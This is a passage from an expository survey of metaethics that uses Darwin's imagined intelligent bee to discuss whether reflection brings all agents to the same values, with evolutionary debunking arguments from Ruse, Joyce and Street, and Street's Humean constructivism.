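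But this does not fit Darwin's bee, who thinks killing the drones is a sacred duty. Sobel borrows a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard's opposition to cruelty was different, because he wanted not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. He called attitudes like this ideals. The worker bee's attitude is an ideal, since she would want herself to kill the drones even if she lost the urge. A human who opposes the killing as an ideal would want herself to spare the drones even if she were a worker with a worker's instincts. So the two disagree about what to do in the same circumstances. Smith's view requires all rational agents to share their ideals, and also to agree on which of their preferences are ideals and which are tastes.

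None of Smith's conditions seems likely to change the worker's mind. She knows that natural selection gave her the hatred because it served the colony, but she cares about the colony, so this may only reassure her. She can imagine exactly what a dying drone feels, but without some sympathy for drones this may not move her, just as a torturer may know exactly what his victim feels. Her desires are also coherent, since nearly all of them serve the good of the colony, and concern for a useless brother would not fit with the rest.

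Smith could say that, to be coherent, the bee should also ask why the good of *her* colony matters and not the good of any bee, and "because it is mine" looks like a poor answer. It may be one, but human parents give much the same answer about their own children, and few of them think that full rationality would make them stop. If a bee has to give up her partiality to count as rational, parents may have to give up theirs.

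Smith acknowledges in a later paper, *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, that reflective equilibrium has a garbage-in, garbage-out problem: people whose starting premises are far enough off cannot reason their way to moral knowledge. A human and the bee could each say this about the other, and neither could settle the matter by reflecting further from her own starting point.

Sobel concludes only that Smith has given no good reason to expect convergence, and that nothing in his account of full rationality guarantees it. This does not prove that the worker would hold out. But if she did, Smith's theory would imply that humans have no reasons for anything. Because his formula covers all possible agents, the mere possibility of a rational bee who held out, or of the ideally coherent Caligula of later debates, would have the same result.

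Sobel suggests a milder version on which people would keep whatever reasons all rational agents agreed on. Even on this version, a human might lose her reason to look after an incurably ill brother who was a burden to everyone else, because the bee would want herself to let him die if she were in the human's place.

### Rigidifying

Lewis avoids this result because the bee simply isn't one of "us". But a theory that ties value to our attitudes has a problem of its own when people ask what would have been good if those attitudes had been different. Lewis denied that his theory implied that different things would then have been values, but admitted that it came "too close for comfort". Rigidifying is meant to remove the discomfort, and it works like this:

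1. Begin with a definition that has not been rigidified: something is good if and only if we would approve of it on reflection.
2. Imagine that our lineage had evolved like bees, and that reflection would not have removed the difference. In that world, we would approve on reflection of killing our brothers.
3. Ask whether the killing is good there. The definition looks to whatever attitudes we have in that world, and there we approve. So the sentence "If we had evolved like bees, killing brothers would be good" comes out true.
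4. Now add a word to the definition: something is good if and only if we would approve of it on reflection from the attitudes we *actually* have.
5. Ask again. The killing still takes place in the imagined world, but the attitudes that count are those of people in the real one. Assuming that they would condemn the killing on reflection, the sentence comes out false.

The definition in step 1 gives the better answer for some words. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, asks whether *The Simpsons* would still be funny if everyone's sense of humour had changed so much that it amused nobody. He thinks most people would say no, and would answer similarly about what is tasty or fashionable. He favours treating moral words the same way, but acknowledges that many people have different intuitions about them.

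Vallentyne describes the case that makes people want to rigidify the definition. Evolutionary mutations, or some change in the atmosphere, might make everyone approve of torture for fun. Most people feel that torture for fun would still be wrong and that those who approved of it would have become depraved, which is also what a rigidified definition implies.

He compares the word "wrong", rigidified in this way, to "water". People pick out water as the clear stuff that flows in rivers, but the word names whatever has the same chemical structure as that stuff, which is H2O. If some other liquid had filled the rivers, it would not have been water. Likewise, the actions people actually disapprove of might share some feature, such as failing to produce as much happiness as possible. "Wrong" would then name that feature in every imaginable world, whatever the inhabitants thought of it. Vallentyne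 concludes that a rigidified theory is a form of objectivism, because our attitudes help us identify what wrongness is but are not part of it.

Street disagrees, because the bees can do the same with their own word "good". If the difference between the species survives reflection, the results are symmetrical:

| Speaker | Sentence | Before rigidifying | After rigidifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | "If we had evolved like bees, killing brothers would be good." | True | False |
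| Bee | "If we had evolved like apes, sparing brothers would be good." | True | False |

The two sides then use "good" in different senses, so their claims do not conflict, and both are right. Street adds that no standard independent of both sets of attitudes makes one sense better than the other, so neither side can accuse the other of a mistake. She therefore does not count rigidified theories as realist.

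Street and Vallentyne can both be right about how the word works. Vallentyne asks what it names, and once people have rigidified it, it names the same feature of actions in every world they describe. Street asks whether creatures who named a different feature would be missing anything. If people on another planet used the sound "water" for some other liquid in their rivers, they would be missing nothing, and nobody would think they had got water wrong. But people who condemn killing brothers usually think that the bees have got something wrong, and the comparison with water does not support that belief.

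Suppose that someone who cares about justice dislikes selfish people, and also dislikes himself in any possible world where he is selfish. Smith had pointed out in 1989 that such dislike is symmetrical, because in one of those worlds the person's selfish self dislikes his actual self for caring about anyone else. Each dislike looks peculiar when compared with the other, and extending them across possible worlds makes neither less arbitrary.

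Rigidifying does have a practical use. Suppose a government could release a drug that would make everyone approve of torture, even on reflection. On the definition in step 1, releasing it would make torture good, and officials could offer that as a justification. On the rigidified definition, the drug would only make people approve of something bad, and anyone who objected beforehand could truthfully say so. But once the drug had worked, people could rigidify again from their new attitudes, and their claim that torture is good would be just as true.

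So the move lets humans consistently condemn, in their own language, what bee-like humans would do. But it gives a bee no reason to spare her brother. It also gives a human no reason to think her own starting attitudes are better than the bee's, because the move would have worked equally well whatever attitudes she had started with.

Anyone who thinks the bees are mistaken has to make a stronger claim, such as the realist's claim that humans and bees use "good" in the same sense and really disagree. But humans have to rely on judgements that natural selection has influenced when they try to find out what is good, as Street points out, and the bees would have to do the same.

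## Evolutionary debunking arguments, 1986 to 2006: Ruse, Joyce and Street

Learning where a belief came from can remove the justification for holding it. If a woman trusts a restaurant because of a glowing review and then discovers that the owner's brother wrote it, she loses her reason for thinking the food is good, though she hasn't learned that it is bad. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument. From the 1980s on, a biologist and several philosophers argued that evolutionary explanations remove the justification for moral beliefs, or at least for moral beliefs as realists understand them.

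### Wilson's termites

The biologist was Edward O. Wilson, an authority on social insects and the best-known advocate of sociobiology, which explains social behaviour in evolutionary terms. *Comparative Social Theory* (Wilson 1979), a lecture he gave at the University of Michigan, opens with a speech by a termite. The termite's ancestors had grown to ten kilograms, evolved larger brains and learned to write in scent. Termite scholars had then refined their ethics into precise principles, most of which they found self-evident and universal. According to these principles, workers must not reproduce, personal rights are evil, and the caste system is sacred. Sick and injured termites should joyfully give up their bodies as food, since "it is more blessed to be eaten than to eat".

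Wilson imagines that some termite scientists suspect these principles only reflect the peculiarities of termite evolution, while scholars in the "termitities" refuse to believe it. Huxley had made much the same joke about his drone. Unlike Darwin's bee, Wilson's termites have spent a long time criticising and refining their values. Wilson takes for granted that they still had termite values at the end.

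Wilson's account of humans makes this less obvious. He thought natural selection had led people to care most about themselves and their close relatives, and very little about anything several hundred years away, but that unusual education and reflection could lead them to care a great deal about distant generations. If humans can change their initial attitudes that much, termites might be able to change theirs somewhat too. Wilson thought such change had a limit, because culture can never become completely independent of the genes.

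He also considered whether a termite civilisation was possible. High intelligence might require communication mainly by sight and sound, a body large enough to carry a brain of ten billion neurons, and a mammal-like social life. If so, every civilisation would be roughly human-like, and scientists might be able to work out a universal ethics by studying them. Wilson very much doubted this and expected each intelligent species to have its own inborn moral predispositions.

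### Ruse and Wilson on redundant moral truths

Wilson and the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse turned the fantasy into an argument. Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, hold that people think morally because of "epigenetic rules", inherited biases in how a mind develops. The rules make some beliefs and feelings easier to acquire than others, but they don't force anyone to acquire them.

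Some of Ruse and Wilson's best evidence was about colour. The Dani people of New Guinea had very few colour words. Dani volunteers learned invented words for blue, green, yellow and red about twice as fast as others learned invented words for the colours in between. Ruse and Wilson admitted that examples like this were of little direct interest to moral philosophers.

Their main moral example was incest between brothers and sisters. The children of such couples more often inherit two copies of a defective gene, so they are more likely to be ill or to die young. Natural selection therefore favoured an inhibition that stops children who live closely together before the age of about six from forming strong sexual bonds with each other later. The inhibition also affects unrelated children, including those who grew up together on Israeli kibbutzim. Many societies turned the aversion into a taboo,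 usually without knowing anything about the genetics.

Ruse and Wilson held that morality is relative to the species, not the individual. Since a species' epigenetic rules depend on its history, they expected moral premises to differ from one intelligent species to another. They could easily imagine aliens who thought it highly moral to commit incest, kill their parents or eat one another's faeces. If humans had descended from different ancestors, they might do these things too and feel certain that they were right. But humans share most of their epigenetic rules, so Ruse and Wilson expected human cultures to have broadly similar moralities.

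Ruse and Wilson concluded that there are no objective moral truths. Their main argument was that evolution makes such truths redundant, because people would think about right and wrong exactly as they do now even if there were none. They held that people believe in an objective morality because the belief makes them cooperate more reliably, which helped their ancestors to reproduce. And if there were objective moral truths, they saw no reason to suppose that human evolution had led people to believe them, so that, for all anyone knows, cannibalism is obligatory.

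This argument supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. If moral truths play no part in explaining moral beliefs, those beliefs are no evidence that such truths exist, but the truths could still exist without anyone knowing them. The alien example also shows little about reflection. Ruse and Wilson describe the aliens as certain that killing their parents is right, but do not say that the aliens have thought about it for long. Someone could accept everything in the paper about epigenetic rules and still expect the aliens to change their minds after more thought.

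### Joyce's pill

Most moral philosophers ignored the argument. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Mogensen (2014) gives Richard Joyce and Sharon Street much of the credit for changing this. Joyce made his case in two books, *The Myth of Morality* (2001) and *The Evolution of Morality* (2006).

In the first, he defended an error theory. He imagined a gladiator called Celadus, who is forced to fight under rules that forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes. The rule applies to Celadus whether he likes it or not, but if throwing sand is the only way to save his life, he has no real reason to obey it. People who call murder wrong think that morality, unlike the gladiators' rules, gives a murderer a real reason not to kill, even if killing would get him everything he wants.

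Joyce largely accepted Smith's view that a person's reasons depend on what they would want if they were fully rational. But Joyce didn't believe that all fully rational people would want the same things. He concluded that nobody has reasons of the kind that morality requires, and that moral claims are therefore untrue. This argument would fail if all fully rational people did want the same things.

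In the second book, Joyce argues that people came to make moral judgements because these judgements strengthened our ancestors' motivation to cooperate. Cooperation often benefits people in the long run, but quicker rewards are tempting and people are good at finding excuses. Someone who merely wants to keep a promise may talk herself out of it, but she is harder to tempt if she thinks she *must* keep it and would deserve punishment for breaking it.

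This takes more than an inhibition like the one Ruse and Wilson described. A woman from a kibbutz may feel no attraction to the men she grew up with, but she need not think relationships with them are wrong. Joyce imagines a community of people who never kill or steal, just because they don't want to. These people have inhibitions, but they don't think killing and stealing are prohibited, so they have no morality.

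Joyce's debunking argument begins with a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. A man discovers that someone slipped him this pill years ago and that it is the only source of his belief. He should stop believing that Napoleon lost until he finds some evidence, because the pill would have given him the belief whatever had happened at the battle. He shouldn't conclude that Napoleon won, either.

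Joyce then changes the pill so that it gives people the concept of Napoleon, without which they could have no beliefs about him. This is closer to his account of morality. Culture settles much of what people consider right and wrong, but Joyce thinks they would lack the concepts of obligation, desert and fairness if their ancestry had been different. So the argument applies to every belief that something is right, wrong, fair or deserved, whether or not natural selection favoured that particular belief.

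The argument does not apply to every belief that natural selection favoured. Suppose a woman is running from three lions, sees two of them give up, and works out that one is still chasing her. Getting the sum right helps her only because there really is one lion left. Any explanation of why evolution favoured good arithmetic therefore assumes the arithmetic is true. Joyce thinks moral beliefs are different, because they would have encouraged cooperation whether or not they were true.

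Mogensen thinks that Joyce and Ruse confuse two kinds of explanation. Natural selection can explain why a species has some trait, but events within an individual's lifetime also help explain how she came to have it. The two explanations are compatible, just as the assassination of an archduke and the system of alliances both help explain the First World War. So even if moral truth plays no part in the evolutionary explanation of a woman's belief that slavery is wrong, it might still help explain how she came to believe it. Joyce could fairly reply that someone has to show how it does.

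### Morality as a useful fiction

In *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce proposes that people keep talking about right and wrong but treat morality as a useful fiction. He compares this to a man who wants to get fit and tells himself that he must do fifty sit-ups every day. The man knows that forty-nine would do nearly as well, and would say so if asked seriously. But while exercising he puts this out of his mind, because if he lets himself off one sit-up he will soon let himself off twenty. Similarly, people could go on thinking "stealing is wrong" when tempted to steal, and save the admission that it is untrue for settings like a philosophy seminar.

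Suppose the hive reflects perfectly and still holds that workers have a duty to kill drones, while the apes reflect equally well and hold that the killing is wrong. Joyce's first book implies that both claims are untrue, as any species' moral claims would be. His second book implies that neither species is justified in its claim. Agreement between them would not provide a justification, because two people who had both taken the Napoleon pill would also agree without being justified.

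The hive might also have no moral concepts. Darwin's bee needed conflicting impulses to develop a conscience, and on Joyce's account moral judgement likewise serves to overcome temptation. Workers who never felt tempted to neglect the colony would have little use for moral judgement. They could value the colony and reflect forever on how best to serve it without ever judging that anything was right or wrong.

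If the bees did feel tempted, they could adopt a useful fiction of their own, but which fiction is useful depends on what its users want. A hive that wanted to get rid of its drones might benefit from pretending that killing them was a sacred duty. Joyce's proposal therefore doesn't give the two species a reason to adopt the same moral fiction.

### Tendencies and judgements in Street's argument

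Joyce's argument is about morality, while Street's covers every judgement about what people have reason to do, including reasons to look after themselves. She argues that these judgements would be unjustified if realism were true, and she takes this as a reason to reject realism rather than the judgements.

Street's premise is that natural selection has had a tremendous influence on the content of people's evaluative judgements. In nearly all cultures, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that kindness calls for kindness in return, and that deliberate harm is a reason to avoid or punish the person who did it. They could logically have believed instead that being helped is a reason to do harm in return and that altruists deserve punishment. Street says that if most people believed this, it would be powerful evidence against her premise. Chimpanzees also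 seem to feel that they should help those who have groomed them or shared food with them, which suggests that some of these attitudes are older than humanity.

This influence was indirect, since selection acted on wordless tendencies and not on full judgements, which require language and the ability to step back and ask whether one is right. People can disown these tendencies. When two people's full judgements differ, Street expects the cause to be mostly culture or upbringing, and she thinks selection probably favoured flexibility above all. But she argues that if the tendencies had been very different, the judgements would have been too.

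Besides people who had evolved like lions, Street imagines people who had evolved more like bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees. They would have felt that all sorts of situations called for sex with all sorts of partners. If people had evolved more like social insects, she suggests, they would have cared far more about the community than about their own survival.

Street presumes that the reflective judgements of all these creatures would have differed from ours. She means judgements reached with the amount of reflection that people ordinarily do, and she doesn't argue that the differences would survive idealized reflection. Her case against realism requires only that evolution had a large influence on the judgements people reason with.

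Some philosophers doubt that this premise is well supported. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical objections to Street's and Joyce's evolutionary hypotheses, and suggests that no plausible substitute is likely to support their debunking arguments. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, agrees that the biology matters but thinks that debunkers' best empirical case combines Street's evolutionary claims with Ruse's.

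### A boat to Bermuda

Street asks realists how the evolutionary influences on our judgements are related to the independent truths that realists believe in. Realists can say either that there is no relation or that there is one. She thinks both answers are unacceptable, so she calls this choice the Darwinian dilemma.

Suppose a realist says that evolutionary influences on our evaluative judgements have no relation to evaluative truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine where the boat goes. It might arrive, but only by luck. Natural selection would have pushed people towards some of the huge number of logically possible evaluative judgements regardless of their truth, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if those judgements were mostly true. The realist therefore has to conclude that most of our evaluative judgements are probably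 false, which Street finds far-fetched.

The realist could answer that people have spent thousands of years reflecting on their values, and that reflection might correct for evolution's influence. Street accepts that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But she replies that it works by testing some evaluative judgements against others, and the realist has offered no reason to think that any of them escaped the influence of natural selection. Reflection then uses "contaminated tools" on contaminated judgements, and won't make them any purer.

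She thinks science avoids this problem because people's starting beliefs about ordinary facts are not mostly wrong. Noticing fires and predators helped our ancestors because fires could burn them and predators could eat them. Scientists can therefore test some factual beliefs against others without having reason to suspect them all.

Evolution's contamination of the tools of reflection does not show that apes and insects would reach different endpoints. Some of Freivogel's simulated agents reached the same endpoint from different starting opinions, with no truth to guide them. But even if the two species did agree, a realist who saw no relation between evolution and truth would still need a reason to think that the values they agreed on were true.

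### Tracking the truth

The realist can say instead that natural selection favoured creatures who could recognise evaluative truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to Street that evolution may have selected humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed. She calls this the tracking account. Because it is a claim about why people have the values they do, it has to compete with other scientific explanations.

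Street's alternative to the tracking account is the adaptive link account. A hot surface makes a person pull her hand away, and an insect makes a Venus flytrap snap shut. Both mechanisms link a circumstance to a response that helps the organism survive or reproduce. Evaluative judgements do this too, but more flexibly. A person who thinks that receiving a favour is a reason to return it will tend to return favours, and this helped our ancestors to reproduce whether or not the judgement was true.

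Street gives three grounds for preferring the adaptive link account. One is parsimony. On both accounts, parents who thought they should care for their children raised more of them. The tracking account also requires that there be an independent truth about what parents should do and that they perceived it, but this doesn't help explain why they had more surviving children.

Her next ground is clarity. The realist has to explain how perceiving an independent truth about value would help an organism, because knowing a truth isn't always useful. Most organisms gain nothing from detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves, for example, and the ability to detect them would waste energy. Knowing about a predator helps an animal because the predator might eat it. An independent truth about value can't harm an animal in that way, at least if it is the kind of truth that non-naturalists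 believe in.

Street also thinks the adaptive link account explains much more. People tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which makes sense if the tendency directed help towards relatives and those likely to return it. The tracking account can't easily explain this tendency if, as many people now think, being an outsider is no reason to be treated worse. Nor does it explain why nobody thinks the fact that an object is purple is a reason to scream at it. The realist can insist that this judgement is false, but on the adaptive link account, people never came to hold it because screaming at purple things would have been useless or harmful.

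A defender of the tracking account might still argue that it explains the judgements people reach after correcting their prejudices. Street replies that the adaptive link account can also explain these judgements, because people can reject one evolved tendency on the basis of other values they hold. She also rejects other realist replies, including the claims that moral knowledge is a by-product of general intelligence and that pain is bad whatever anyone thinks of it.

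### How anti-realism escapes

Anti-realists agree with realists that the overlap between what evolution favoured and what is valuable is no coincidence. Breaking a bone is bad, and evolutionary theory would have predicted that people would think so. But anti-realists think natural selection led people to dislike breaking their bones, rather than to notice that broken bones were bad independently of anyone's attitudes. In their view, broken bones are bad because that dislike survives scrutiny in light of people's other values. A judgement that would not survive such scrutiny is still a mistake. Street holds that nothing was valuable before there was life, because things became valuable only once living things began to value them.

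Street considers an objection to her own anti-realism. Anti-realists seem to think their theory is true whatever anyone's attitudes are, so if they reached it by relying on evolved values, the dilemma might apply to them as well. She replies that they did not have to rely on those values, because an alien investigator with entirely different values could consider the same arguments and become an anti-realist for the same reasons. Humans and aliens could therefore agree about what value is and still disagree about almost every question of what is valuable.

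The reply assumes that the alien shares our standards for what counts as a good reason to *believe* something. Street admits that this is a complication, because she thinks her dilemma may also apply to realism about those standards. She also says that any good causal explanation of our values, Darwinian or not, would raise the dilemma if it covered enough of them and worked better without assuming independent truths.

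### What happens to the bee's reasons

Joyce and Street draw very different conclusions from similar evolutionary stories. On the constructivist view Street uses as her example, a worker bee who has reflected perfectly and still thinks she should kill her brother is right about her reasons. A human parent can be equally right that he should protect his son. Both can know what they should do, but what they know depends on attitudes that could have been different.

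Joyce and Street disagree less about reasons than about morality. In *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce, like Street, held that a person's reasons depend on what that person would want after reflecting properly, so he could accept that the bee has a reason to kill her brother. But he denies that she has a moral duty to do it, because he thinks a duty would have to give everyone reasons. If moral duties don't have to do that, some moral claims might be true in much the way that Street's claims about reasons are. If they do, Street's anti-realism preserves people's reasons to be kind or honest but may not preserve anything Joyce would call morality.

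### What debunking presupposes

Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), gave arguments of this sort a common form:

1. Evolution explains why people hold some evaluative belief.
2. Evolution does not track the truth about value.
3. So people are not justified in holding the belief.

Kahane argued that step 2 makes sense only if there is an objective truth that evolved attitudes could miss. If the good for a bee is whatever she would value after reflection, her starting attitudes help determine what is valuable for her and are not attempts to detect a value that exists apart from them. It is then no objection to those attitudes that natural selection produced them without regard to the truth. Joyce denies that step 2 requires a view about objectivity.

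Even on an ideal-attitude theory, a person can be wrong about what she would value after reflection, and evolution might cause the error. For example, natural selection may have made revenge feel more important to her than it would if she reflected. An anti-realist who learned this would have a reason to distrust her anger. But she would have no reason to suspect that all of her values might be false however well they fit together after reflection.

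Kahane also warned against using evolutionary debunking arguments selectively. Peter Singer, for example, has argued that evolutionary explanations undermine many ordinary moral beliefs but not utilitarianism. Yet if natural selection explains why people put their own children first, it may also explain why they think suffering is bad. Someone who uses the argument against one belief has to show that it doesn't also undermine the beliefs they want to keep.

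### The whale's tail

Even if evolution had tracked the truth, some people would find it unsettling that they might have evolved other values. Mogensen points out that this possibility upset Darwin's early critics most. Cobbe complained that Darwin had reduced the moral sense to a "provincial prejudice" of one small world, and an anonymous writer in the *Edinburgh Review* objected that his theory made it the result of "a series of accidents".

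Mogensen explains the difference with the tail of a whale. A fish has a vertical tail and beats it from side to side, but a whale has a horizontal one and beats it up and down. Natural selection explains why whales have tails that are good for swimming, but not why the tails are horizontal, since vertical ones would apparently have worked as well. They are horizontal because whales descend from land mammals that flexed their spines up and down as they ran. Human values might likewise depend on both what was useful and an accident of ancestry.

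This worry is distinct from the worry about unreliability, which can arise without it. Suppose that, contrary to Wilson's doubts, all civilisations are roughly human-like, and every intelligent species evolves the same values because they help it reproduce. Then nobody's values would depend on which species they came from, but Street could still argue that natural selection favoured those values because they aided reproduction, not because they were true. Mogensen thinks that the usual arguments from unreliability fail and that contingency provides a better argument.

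Contingency alone doesn't seem to be the problem, though, since people know many things only because of where they happened to go to school. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that if a belief's accidental origin gives people a reason to doubt it, this is because of disagreement. On this view, learning that someone with a different background would have reached the opposite view matters in the same way as meeting someone who holds it.

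The obvious difficulty is that intelligent bees don't exist, so any disagreement with them is imaginary. The philosopher G. A. Cohen found an imaginary disagreement just as disturbing as a real one would have been. He had grown up in a communist home and remained a strict egalitarian, and he imagined an identical twin who had grown up in a politically moderate home and come to tolerate some inequality. The philosopher Roger White replied that someone could disagree with any view, so a merely imaginary opponent is no threat.

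Mogensen answers White with a story about eighteen people sharing a restaurant bill. Seventeen of them are experts at mental arithmetic. The other diner works out that each person owes $43, but the experts all get $45, so he should obviously doubt his answer. Now suppose he foresees that they will get $45 and uses a ray gun to change their minds before they finish the sum. Nobody ever disagrees with him, but he should be no more confident than in the first case, because only his own arbitrary interference prevented the disagreement.

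Perhaps intelligent bees don't exist for an equally arbitrary reason. If only an accident of evolution made apes intelligent and not bees, and intelligent bees would have rejected human values, then people should give the bees' opinion the same weight as if those bees existed.

It also matters why the two sides disagree. When a father overrates his daughter's violin playing, a listener can put it down to his love for her. But evolution explains why humans care about their brothers as well as why the bee is biased against hers, so it doesn't give humans a similar reason to dismiss her view. Mogensen argues that people can't give their own moral intuitions special weight just because they are their own, so learning about the bee should make them less confident in those intuitions.

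Klenk (2018), in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, thinks this argument fails if it is meant to undermine every moral belief. If humans had evolved slightly differently, they would still have shared many of our moral beliefs. If they had evolved very differently, they might have rejected those beliefs, but Klenk argues that they would not have been our epistemic peers. Epistemic peers are people who have equally good evidence and handle it equally well, or, on a broader definition, people who are equally likely to be right.

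This objection leaves room for contingency to undermine some moral beliefs. It is also harder to apply to a bee who has reflected perfectly, because she knows every fact that an ideal human would know and reasons just as well. The two differ only in their moral intuitions, so a human who refused to treat her as a peer would need some reason to trust human intuitions more than hers.

Anti-realists like Street can also deny that the human and the bee disagree. Klenk counts two people as disagreeing only if they understand the disputed claim in the same way. If the human and the bee are each talking about their own reasons, they can both be right, and neither has to become less confident. Realists who think both are talking about the same independent truth can't say this. If they also believe that natural selection led humans to track that truth, they have to explain why it would have led bees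 to different values.

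## Humean constructivism and coherent creatures with alien values, 2008 to 2025

Two years after she set out the Darwinian dilemma, Street began to explain in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) what makes the human and the bee each right, if each is talking about their own reasons. Her theory is a form of Humean constructivism, named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought that reasoning alone could not give anyone a goal.

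### Survival, death and a poisonous plant

Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Street's definition of a reason, which is roughly:

X is a reason for A to do Y = the judgement that X is a reason for A to do Y withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgements about reasons

A's standpoint is the whole set of her values. Street uses "value" here to mean taking some fact as a reason for some response, which is more than having an urge. A worker bee who feels like stinging a drone doesn't value killing him unless she also takes some fact, such as his eating the winter honey, as a reason to sting.

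Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, retells Street's simplest example. One organism values only its own survival, and another values only its own death. Each comes across a plant without knowing that it is poisonous. The first has a reason to leave the plant alone, and the second has a reason to eat it. If the plant were nutritious, their reasons would be reversed. Either organism can be wrong about the plant, and so about what to do, but not about its one value, because it has no other value to test that one against and Street thinks no outside standard applies.

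A creature with several values can also hold a mistaken one, which fails by the standards of the others. To tell whether a value fails, one has to know what follows from the others. Greif imagines Joe, who judges that he absolutely must be home before midnight and knows that only the last train can get him there in time, yet sees no reason to catch it. Street would say that he isn't really judging that he must get home, just as someone with no children isn't a parent. She would not accuse him of breaking a rule he ought to obey, because taking the necessary means to one's ends is part of what valuing *is*. So someone who judges that she must get to Rome at once has a reason to fly if nothing else is fast enough, even if this hasn't occurred to her.

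Similarly, nobody can judge both that she has a reason to do something and that she has no reason to do it, if she is fully aware of making both judgments. Greif finds little else in Street's account of how reasons follow from values.

On Street's theory, the results of this scrutiny hold even if nobody carries it out. A worker who never reflects still has whatever reasons follow from her values and the facts, and idealized reflection would only show her what they are. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, by contrast, was something a person would have to go through.

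The rules of Street's procedure don't specify what is worth valuing. Greif compares them to Rawls's example of gamblers who place a series of fair bets. Any resulting distribution of money is fair, because there is no standard for who should have won apart from the outcome of the bets. Street likewise has no independent test for the values the procedure produces. In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), she accepts that anyone who had entered the world with radically different values would have had, or come to have, radically different reasons.

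Street does have a view about what happens when values conflict. Suppose a woman judges that she should eat a bowl of chili and also that she should live a long and healthy life. The chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. According to Street, the judgement about her life prevails because it is more deeply *hers*, in that it supports and is supported by many other things she values.

### Two reflective agents: an illustration

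An invented example shows how such a procedure could treat creatures like Darwin's bee. A human-like agent and a bee-like agent each have three attitudes, and the numbers stand for how strongly the agent holds each one.

| Strength | Human-like agent | Bee-like agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Spare individuals suffering | See colonies through the winter |
| 5 | Treat like cases alike | Treat like cases alike |
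| 3 | Put my own family first | Put my own colony first |

When two of its attitudes conflict, each agent drops the weaker one. This rule is a crude version of Street's idea that stronger values prevail.

The human-like agent notices that other people's children suffer just as hers do. By the standard of her strongest attitude, these are like cases, so putting her own family first conflicts with treating like cases alike. She drops the family preference because it is the weaker of the two attitudes (3 against 5), and now wants to spare everyone suffering. The bee-like agent notices that the colony in the next tree can starve just as hers can. She stops putting her own colony first and now wants every colony to survive.

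Both agents have widened their concern, but they disagree about drones. Suppose the drones eat honey the colony needs for the winter, and killing them is the easiest way to save it. The human-like agent objects because the drones would suffer. The bee-like agent has no attitude that counts against the killing, and she is now willing to help neighbouring colonies kill their drones too. Treating like cases alike doesn't protect the drones, because she judges likeness by what someone contributes to a colony's survival, and by that standard a drone is nothing like a worker.

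The bee-like agent could also have a fourth starting attitude, to spare individuals suffering, with a strength of 9. Killing drones would conflict with it. But workers build the large wax cells in which drones develop, so they could build fewer of them and have fewer drones to feed. If that would also get the colony through the winter, the bee could satisfy both of her strongest attitudes. She would then be like the superior bee Sidgwick described, who would want a milder solution to the population question.

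Unlike the human-like agent, she would still object if someone could break up a colony painlessly and find its members new homes. Her mildness may also depend on having planned ahead. If too many drones have already hatched and honey is short, her two strongest attitudes conflict. She spares the drones because her sympathy has a strength of 9 and the competing attitude has a strength of 8, but if her sympathy had a strength of only 7, she would kill them. The rule is crude here, since it makes her give up one attitude altogether when someone really reflecting could compromise.

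Sympathy made the bee milder only because the bee had it from the start, and Sidgwick never said where his bee would get it. The widening of the human-like agent's concern also depended on how strong her preferences were. If her family preference had had a strength of 6, she would have dropped the principle of treating like cases alike and gone on putting her own children first.

### Where the procedure gives no answer

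If two conflicting attitudes are equally strong, the rule doesn't settle which to drop. Street's theory has a similar difficulty, which *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* illustrates with a confused person at lunch. She judges that she ought, all things considered, to have the soup and not the salad, but also that she ought to have the salad and not the soup, and she knows that she can't have both. On Street's account, judgements that contradict each other this directly aren't genuine, so neither can give her a reason. She therefore has no reason to have either the soup or the salad, although both are tasty, cheap and filling.

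Street could point out that the person also judges that she ought to eat *something*. But the rule about means covers only necessary means, and the soup isn't necessary, because the salad would do. If Street extended the rule to sufficient means, a person who ought to relieve her hunger would have a reason to kill herself, since that would also end the hunger. Street could say that this reason is very slight. But most people firmly judge that they have no such reason at all, and on Street's theory a firm judgement is supposed to prevail over a weak one.

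Street takes imaginary eccentrics seriously, so she can't dismiss the confused diner for being odd. The diner is less of a problem for claims about idealized reflection, because by the end of it she would no longer hold both judgements, though the theory doesn't determine which one she would keep.

Greif makes a more damaging objection to the idea that stronger values take priority. Suppose Joe cares more about a long and healthy life than about smoking. If he starts from his health, he should conclude that he has reason to give up smoking. But he could start from smoking and conclude that he needn't live so long. This may be foolish, but Greif sees no reason to deny that Joe is still valuing things. If putting stronger values first were part of what valuing is, nobody could give his own values too much or too little weight, and people obviously do. So the priority of stronger values looks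 like a claim about how people *ought* to reason, and Street's theory is not supposed to assume any such claims.

The objection also applies to the two agents in the illustration. If the bee-like agent started by putting her own colony first, she would give up treating like cases alike and never come to care about the hive next door. Street could accept that there is no fact about which order is correct. Many creatures would then have no single endpoint, even if they knew every fact and reasoned without error.

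Greif also thinks that the theory gives no way of identifying which of a person's values are mistaken, and that it makes what is true for that person depend partly on false judgements. His last charge is that it is a kind of individual relativism rather than a new theory. Street could agree with this and keep all of her arguments, because she never claimed that everyone would have the same reasons.

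### Does valuing commit anyone to a particular value?

Street's case for the Humean version of constructivism is largely negative. She examines the best attempts to derive values from agency as such, which she compares to pulling "the rabbit of substantive reasons" out of a "formalist hat", and tries to show that they fail.

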